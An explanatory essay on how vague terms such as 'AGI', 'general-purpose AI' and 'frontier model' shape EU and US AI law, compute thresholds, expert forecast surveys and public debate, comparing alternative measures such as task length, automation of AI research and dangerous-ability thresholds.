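| Machine-based | Hardware and software | Almost no computer program |
| Autonomy | Some independence from human involvement | Tools that a person operates entirely by hand |
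| Adaptiveness | Nothing, since a system only "may" change after release | Nothing |
| Objectives | A goal, either written down or learned | Very little |
| Inference | Working out from input how to generate outputs | Most ordinary software |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions or similar | Very little |
| Influence | An effect on physical or virtual surroundings | Very little |

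Inference is therefore the main element that separates AI from other software, and it is also the least clear of the seven. Every program turns input into output, so inference has to mean more than that. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The guidelines accept two routes to inference: learning from data, and reasoning from knowledge that people have encoded, as in an expert system for medical diagnosis. But an expert system also runs on rules that people wrote, so the line between it and ordinary software depends on how much reasoning it does with them.

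The guidelines then list systems that fall outside the definition, including basic data processing, simple predictions such as using last year's average as this year's forecast, and some established methods of mathematical optimisation. They also exclude classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by a fixed formula. Deep Blue, a famous AI system of the 1990s, worked in much this way. Its engineers tuned some of its scoring on grandmaster games, but on a natural reading of the guidelines it would still not count as an AI system under EU law.

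### A spreadsheet, a credit score and a chatbot

The Act clearly doesn't apply to a spreadsheet formula that adds up a column of expenses, because a person wrote the rule and the computer follows it.

A logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, is much harder to place. Suppose a bank uses one to estimate the probability $P$ that a borrower won't repay:

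$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -3 + 0.8m + 2d$$

Here $m$ is the number of payments the borrower missed last year, and $d$ is their debt divided by their annual income. Someone who missed two payments and owes half a year's income has $z = -0.4$, which gives a probability of about 40%.

If software found the numbers −3, 0.8 and 2 by fitting the formula to past loans, it learned them from data, which is one of the two accepted routes to inference. But the guidelines list linear and logistic regression among the established methods that fall outside the definition, on the ground that they don't go beyond basic data processing. That passage can be read narrowly, as covering only regression that helps with some other calculation, but the text doesn't make this clear. Lenders have relied on logistic regression for decades, so the broad reading would exclude many credit scores from the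 Act's rules for high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness.

The bank could also type the finished formula into a spreadsheet. If a credit manager had chosen the same three numbers from experience, the program would be following rules written by a person and would presumably fall outside the Act, even though the applicant would get the same 40%.

ChatGPT is clearly an AI system, since it learned from data and generates content. ELIZA probably isn't, because Weizenbaum wrote its rules by hand. A shop's chatbot that picks from a menu of scripted answers probably isn't either, unless it also reasons from encoded knowledge, which would make it more like an expert system.

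The doubt about the middle case is expensive. A company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €1 billion, that could mean €30 million. The bank can pay for risk management, record-keeping and human oversight that the law may not require, or skip them and risk the fine. It could also replace the fitted numbers with hand-picked ones to stay outside the Act, but that would probably make its lending decisions worse.

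### Substitutes for "AGI"

Neither the EU Act nor California's frontier law uses AGI as a legal category. Borrowing a company's definition would be risky. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) argues that companies' definitions are "political instruments" that direct attention to some capabilities and legitimise the companies' own business models. OpenAI and Microsoft could negotiate AGI out of their contract when it caused trouble, but legislators who want to regulate the most capable models need some way to identify them.

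The EU's substitute is the "general-purpose AI model", which displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act sets no human standard for competence, so a model can qualify even if it does most of those tasks worse than an average adult. California's SB 53 starts from the similar idea of a "foundation model", which Mayer Brown (2025) summarises as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks.

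Both substitutes leave "wide range" undefined, so lawmakers added compute thresholds. These are legal triggers set by the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common estimate of that number for a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the network and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor of six covers making each prediction and correcting the network afterwards. Llama 3.1's largest version has 405 billion adjustable numbers and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

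| Rule | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | About $10^{23}$ operations and the ability to generate language, images or video (Commission guidelines, 2025) | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU, systemic risk | More than $10^{25}$ operations | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California, frontier model | More than $10^{26}$ operations | A public report on each new model |
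| California, large frontier developer | A frontier model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue | A public safety framework, reviewed every year |
| New York, as passed in June 2025 | More than $10^{26}$ operations costing over $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model for over $5 million | A safety plan and incident reports |

Llama 3.1 is above the EU's second threshold but below California's. The EU thresholds have exceptions. A model trained only to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training used ten times the compute of the first threshold, and the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the second.

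New York's governor later negotiated changes that brought the state's law closer to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to enact a law of this kind.

### Frontier models below the line

The threshold of $10^{26}$ operations goes back to a White House order of October 2023, when almost no model had reached it. The idea was that a model above the threshold would be among the most capable in the world. Figures published in December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, undermine this idea. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

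California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that Anthropic's figure already includes both, so they would not push these models over the threshold. The post also quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than the threshold.

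Anthropic could still be covered by SB 53. National Law Review explains that the law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so one model above the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations is enough. In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed that threshold. If they do, Anthropic would still need a safety framework under California law. But the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to its models below the threshold, however capable they were. A rival that reached the frontier without ever crossing the threshold would have no duties under the law.

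Better training methods make this more likely every year. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves each year, a model that would have taken $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 2024 would take $10^{26}$ in 2026 and half that in 2027. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can have the same effect immediately. New York's original wording addressed distillation, but not models that need less compute only because their developers found a better method.

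California's own experts had already argued against fixed thresholds in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out the principles behind SB 53. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* summarises their view that such thresholds are both "too narrow and too broad". They would miss a small model that helps people write malware but cover a huge one that only analyses company accounts. The experts preferred to consider what a model can do, who can use it and how it behaves when testers try to misuse it.

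Legislators still had reasons to prefer compute. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the state must weigh when it reviews the definition. A developer should be able to tell early, ideally before training starts, whether the law will apply. The test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria because a company has to plan and pay for it in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Kaplan reports that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, so an outsider relying on them would have thought the law covered models it didn't.

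The first yearly review, due by 1 January 2027 under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, can only recommend changes. An earlier draft of the bill let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed this power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's thresholds without a new Act.

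### Measuring results instead of effort

A threshold could instead be based on how well a model performs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, the average error a model makes when it predicts text. Researchers often express this loss as perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. A better training method lowers the loss without extra compute, so a limit on loss would cover an efficient model that used too little compute to reach a compute threshold.

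Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in response and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Regulators would also have to test every company's models on the same text, because some text is much easier to predict than other text. The proposed limits were voluntary, and a legal version would need somebody outside the companies to measure loss.

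### Superintelligence and self-improvement in draft laws

At least one US bill does try to define the machines that the frontier laws leave unnamed. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations submit them for government testing. It also defines "artificial superintelligence", by three conditions that a system must meet together:

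- It can work autonomously for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad goals.
- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change itself in ways that might escape human control.

The second condition is what most people mean by AGI. Most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for something far beyond the best humans, but this bill would apply it to a machine that only equals people at most tasks. "Human" and "most" are as vague here as in OpenAI's Charter. This vagueness matters less than it would in a contract, because the compute threshold determines which developers have to take part, and superintelligence is one of the dangers the government would look for.

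California may go further by regulating an activity. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations that would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model "can design its own successor without human input" (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Ziosi describes it as AI fully automating AI research and development.

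Both wordings have a gap that a company could exploit. If AI systems proposed, programmed and tested a new model while a manager approved each stage, the process would include some human input and would not be fully automated. Regulators could close most of the gap by specifying the manager's role, such as reviewing the design and having the power to reject it.

### Tongyong rengong zhineng

Translation can also blur the difference between AGI and the EU's general-purpose AI, which doesn't have to match human performance. The usual Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", but *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose", so a translator could use the same words for both terms.

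In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called on officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. China's leaders may have been making AGI a national goal within weeks of GPT-4's release, or they may have wanted the country to have good large models, a much more ordinary industrial policy. The city of Beijing used the term the following month in the title of a set of measures that dealt largely with computing power, training data, large models and their uses in fields such as medicine, which fits the second reading better. But some Chinese researchers do use the term for human-level machines, so a dictionary definition isn't enough to establish what a given document means.

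A foreign government that always translates the Chinese term as "AGI" will mistake documents about cloud computing for evidence of a race to human-level AI, and may speed up its own programme in response. If it always uses "general-purpose" instead, it could miss a real commitment to AGI. Translators can reduce both risks by printing the Chinese term beside the English one, so that readers can check what the document funds and whether it mentions matching human abilities.

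### In defence of vague terms

Lawyers are used to words like these. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to a car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a bicycle or a toy car. Hart argued that any general word has a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubtful cases, which judges have to decide. Park keepers can still enforce the rule against cars before the doubtful cases are settled. By the same reasoning, the EU can regulate ChatGPT now and leave the credit formula to later guidance and the courts. The Commission says in its guidelines that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible, and it can revise the guidelines as technology changes.

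Exact terms cause problems too, because they make it easy to see how to avoid a rule. By the estimate above, a developer training a model with 400 billion adjustable numbers crosses California's threshold at just under 42 trillion tokens. Stopping at 41 trillion would keep the model below the threshold and reduce its performance very little. A vague standard, such as "among the most capable models", is harder to get around, but companies can't be sure in advance whether they are breaking the law, which is unfair when the penalties are large.

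Legislators can sometimes avoid the problem by regulating a decision, whatever technology made it. American lenders have to tell applicants why they were refused credit, whether a neural network, a formula or a clerk made the decision. EU data-protection law restricts important decisions made solely by automated means, without defining AI. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The applicant with the 40% score may therefore have rights under that law even if the bank's regression isn't an AI system.

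This works less well for general-purpose models, because nobody knows in advance how people will use them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest matching oversight to graded properties of a system, including how autonomous it is, how much it can affect its surroundings and how complex its goals are. They warn that without such grades, regulators may treat very different systems alike. A system that follows a fixed workflow needs less checking than one that chooses its own steps.

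Grading a system takes testing, though, and a developer can't test a model before training it. That conflicts with California's aim of telling companies early whether the law covers them. A two-stage rule would ease this conflict. A simple trigger, such as compute or a company's spending on research, would decide who has to submit models for testing, and the results would decide which further duties apply. The current trigger of $10^{26}$ operations misses some frontier models. A lower one would bring in some harmless models, but their developers would only have to pay for a test.

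## How do unclear terms affect forecasts and public debate, and would other terms do better?

Forecasters can't avoid the word AGI as easily as legislators, who can count arithmetic operations instead. Forecasters want to know when machines will match people, and the answers they get depend heavily on how they describe the match.

### Every task or every job

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and separately when machines could do the same for every occupation. They told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do this for every task by 2047, but for every occupation only by 2116.

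Jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job too. The date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) describes a 2016 survey of 352 researchers in which the date for jobs was also later than the date for tasks. The same gap appeared again in 2022.

| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every job | Gap |
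|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave a later date for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem further away. People may also think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may think about adoption despite being told not to. Whatever the cause, a journalist could use the same survey to report that experts expect human-level AI in 2047 or in 2116.

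The form of a question can change forecasts even when the definitions are identical. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, among other probabilities. They asked the other half for the probability that it would happen within a set number of years. For machines beating humans at every task, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first format and 34 with the second. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave them equal weight.

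A small change in the threshold can change a forecast just as much. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years.

Some surveys use more exact wording. One from 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This wording specifies the share of tasks, the reference group and the year, so experts who disagree with the forecast at least know what it means.

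Forecasts of specific achievements are also easier to check. In 2023, researchers thought AI would need about 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as those with a Millennium Prize. Three years later, Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis. We can see that the forecast was far too slow without defining intelligence, though a strict judge might object that Alpöge steered the search.

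### Comparing forecasts from 2026

Three sets of forecasts from 2026 appear to differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The same month, the news aggregator Digg reported Shane Legg's estimate for "minimal AGI".

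| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it happens this century |
| AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI | Likely in 2027 |
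| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |

The panel's 2050 is not quite a forecast of when the machine will exist. The institute asked when more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI existed, assuming that this happened before 2100. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of that, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%, and the even-odds date is closer to 2057. (These are approximations, because medians don't combine exactly.)

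Questions about a panel's future opinions are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise a report on the panel's early results because it had treated the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario as the probability of that scenario. A forecaster who is certain that 25% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" thinks that scenario has no chance of being the panel's verdict, rather than a 25% chance.

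Forecasts with different milestones can still be compared if reaching one milestone means reaching the other. A system that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would almost certainly beat 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of their non-physical tasks. The AI Futures Project gives this harder milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of the easier one by 2039. The difference in definitions therefore makes the disagreement look smaller than it is.

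The comparison isn't exact. The panel's forecast is for an AI that is on sale, affordable and recognised by the panellists as AGI, while the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The panel also answered months earlier, before METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. That estimate influenced Lifland and colleagues more than any other evidence.

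Legg's forecast fits reasonably well with theirs, since matching ordinary people should be easier than beating top experts. But a system could do "virtually all tasks" and still have a weakness that would fail his test. The forecast about AI researchers can't be put on the same scale, because a machine could replace everyone in an AI laboratory and still be unable to follow a film.

### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

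Asking about specific tasks can reveal what people disagree about. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of US adults with those of Anthropic's staff. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees took part in August. Participants said when they thought AI could do each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

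Employed members of the public also thought, on average, that AI could do 28% of their working hours by 2030, while staff said 75%. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve, although staff who already use AI also report saving much more time with it.

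The gap may partly reflect who took part. People who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join an AI company, and Anthropic's employees have a financial interest in its success. The public could answer "don't know", and 12–21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers. Including them would lower the 39% to roughly a third.

"Nobel-level" is also imprecise. Two developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, received part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. One respondent could therefore think AI had already made a Nobel-level discovery, while another could require the AI to choose the problem and design the experiments itself. This ambiguity is still much smaller than the one in "AGI".

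### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term "AGI" worsens six existing problems, which they call "traps".

Unclear terms can create an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word without noticing that they have different goals. If a minister and a company both promise to prepare for AGI, the minister may be thinking of automated office work and the company of a machine that runs its own laboratory. Vague goals also encourage bad science, because researchers can present almost any result as progress. For example, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a study that treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".

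People may also treat a choice about values as purely technical. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is an example, because a formula can't determine which abilities are worth having. In a "goal lottery", researchers pursue a particular goal because of luck or money. OpenAI's focus on economically valuable work suits a company that sells to employers, but it would give little weight to a disease whose victims can't afford treatment.

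"Generality debt" builds up when developers promise that a system will do everything and put off deciding what it is for. Engineers can test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but they can't list the normal operating conditions of a machine meant for any environment. The last trap is setting a technology's goals without including the people it affects or experts from other fields. An example is image-recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, a fault that persisted more than eight years later.

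The traps are real, but some are weaker arguments against the word AGI than others. The image recognition example shows that exclusion does harm, but image recognition is narrow AI, so the example doesn't show that talk of AGI increases that harm. The illusion of consensus is much more clearly a problem with the word itself.

A clearer definition would deal with some of these problems, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that the Levels of AGI help. But they argue that no definition can remove the term's cultural associations, and that a single grand goal for the field would still crowd out other worthwhile ones. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, though it would be harder for a company to claim to have achieved it.

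### A milestone without consequences?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to AGI for a different reason. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no threshold of general ability will have sudden effects on the world. The first nuclear test in 1945 was unmistakable, and the United States used the bomb in war within weeks. A new AI system, by contrast, has to spread through the economy, which takes years or decades because companies must redesign jobs and people must learn where they can trust it. An announcement of AGI therefore wouldn't help a business plan or a government decide what to do.

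Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, takes a similar view in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. He thinks it doesn't matter whether models are generally intelligent, because they can be useful either way. Students began using chatbots for their homework regardless of whether the models counted as AGI. Price can matter more to a user than general intelligence. OpenAI's o3 cost about $30 per ARC-AGI puzzle in an efficient mode and could cost about $3,000 in another, which would be too expensive for most work no matter how capable the model was.

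Events in September 2026 support this argument. Executives at OpenAI and Nvidia said that AGI had arrived or was arriving, but interest rates barely reacted and no contract depended on their claims.

AI research may be an exception. A company can immediately use a new model to help build the next one, without waiting for customers or regulators. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were each shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Some people expect that AI speeding up its own development would transform the economy, and others doubt it, so METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow. If a threshold with rapid consequences exists, automating AI research is a better candidate than matching humans at everything.

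### Why keep the word?

A goal can be useful even if nobody can define it exactly. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares pursuing AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone leaving New York can head west without deciding where the region begins or which town to visit. Similarly, researchers in 2007 could agree that a program that learned many kinds of tasks was closer to AGI than a better chess program was.

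The comparison also shows when the word is no longer precise enough. A driver heading for "the Bay Area" needs an address once she reaches San Jose. Disputes about GPT-6 Astra likewise need more specific terms. Everyone agrees that it is much more general than Deep Blue, and the remaining questions are about memory, long projects and which humans to compare it with.

A shared term also lets people discuss important changes before they happen. Machines that could do most human cognitive work would affect wages, education and military power, and voters can reasonably ask politicians about them without first agreeing on what percentile of human performance the machines must reach. Changing the name now would make that discussion harder. It might not reduce the hype either, since a company could use "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as loosely as it uses "AGI".

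### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

Better evidence may not end the argument about AGI. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, which people dispute endlessly even though they aren't confused about them. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares more about majority rule and the other about individual rights.

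Gallie set several conditions for such a concept:

- It names an achievement that people value.
- The achievement has several parts, and people can reasonably rank them differently.
- Its meaning can change with circumstances.
- Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use.
- All sides trace the word back to an original example that they accept.
- The competition between them helps to preserve or improve the achievement.

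*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that "intelligence" has several of these features but leaves open whether it has a shared original example. AGI easily meets the middle conditions. It has many parts, such as memory and learning, and researchers weight them differently. The standard has also changed, for example by dropping physical tasks. People who use the term in rival ways certainly know about one another.

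The other conditions are less clearly met. Many people who use the term agree that AGI would be a major achievement but don't value it, because they want to prevent it. The human mind is the obvious original example, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that it is general. The condition of improvement has some support, because the rivalry has produced better tests.

Much of the disagreement also arises simply because people use one name for different things. If Legg and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel compared their definitions, they would see that they had answered different questions and had no reason to argue over the word. The dispute between people who call Astra AGI and people who say it lacks real intelligence is closer to what Gallie had in mind, because stating a definition would clear up the ambiguity without settling which abilities deserve the name.

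A lasting dispute over a term's meaning can be useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite an argument that privacy is essentially contested, and that this helps the idea adapt to new technology. That flexibility suits a value that people want to protect, but it is a problem in a contract or forecast that needs a yes or no by a certain date.

### What other terms measure

Several alternatives avoid asking whether a machine is generally intelligent.

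| Term | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Effects on the economy and society | What any particular machine can do |
| Powerful AI | Expert ability, independence, speed and number of copies, all together | How to judge a system that has only some of these |
| Task length | The longest tasks a system can complete, measured in human working time | Work unlike the test tasks |
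| Automation of AI research | How much AI development AI does | Ability at anything else |
| Dangerous-ability thresholds | Whether a model could help cause a specific harm | Useful abilities and dangers that nobody listed |

"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* shows how one might quantify such effects, with scenarios for 2030 that range from business as usual to faster growth than any in economic history. Growth is much easier to measure than intelligence, but governments may not see a transformation in the figures until it is well under way. Many narrow systems could also cause a transformation together, and a very general machine might cause none if the law kept it out of use.

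Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI" because he thinks "AGI" has picked up too much science fiction and hype. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This description is far more informative than "AGI", but it mixes the ability of a model with the amount of hardware available, so the same model could qualify in a large data centre but not in a small one.

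Measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete gives forecasters a number to predict. A model with a time horizon of three hours at 80% success completes about four in five tasks that take a human expert three hours. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what the longest such horizon would be by the end of the year, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasters could immediately see that progress was ahead of their expectations, without debating what counts as intelligence.

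It is much less clear what a given time horizon means. METR's tasks are mostly software, and GPT-5.5 can do well on long coding tasks but fail to design a bathroom. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. One forecaster in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reduced the required horizon from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier.

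Measuring how much of AI research is automated focuses on the work that might speed up everything else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, so outside checks would make it more convincing. The share of work also doesn't measure speed. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would finish only about 35% more projects in the same time.

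For safety decisions, thresholds for dangerous abilities are the most practical alternative to terms like AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used thresholds based on whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Testers don't need to decide whether the model is intelligent, and the companies can specify in advance what happens if it crosses the threshold, such as tighter security or a delayed release. But an employer can't use a biological weapons threshold to judge which jobs a model can do, and a model could put millions of people out of work while staying below every threshold for dangerous abilities.
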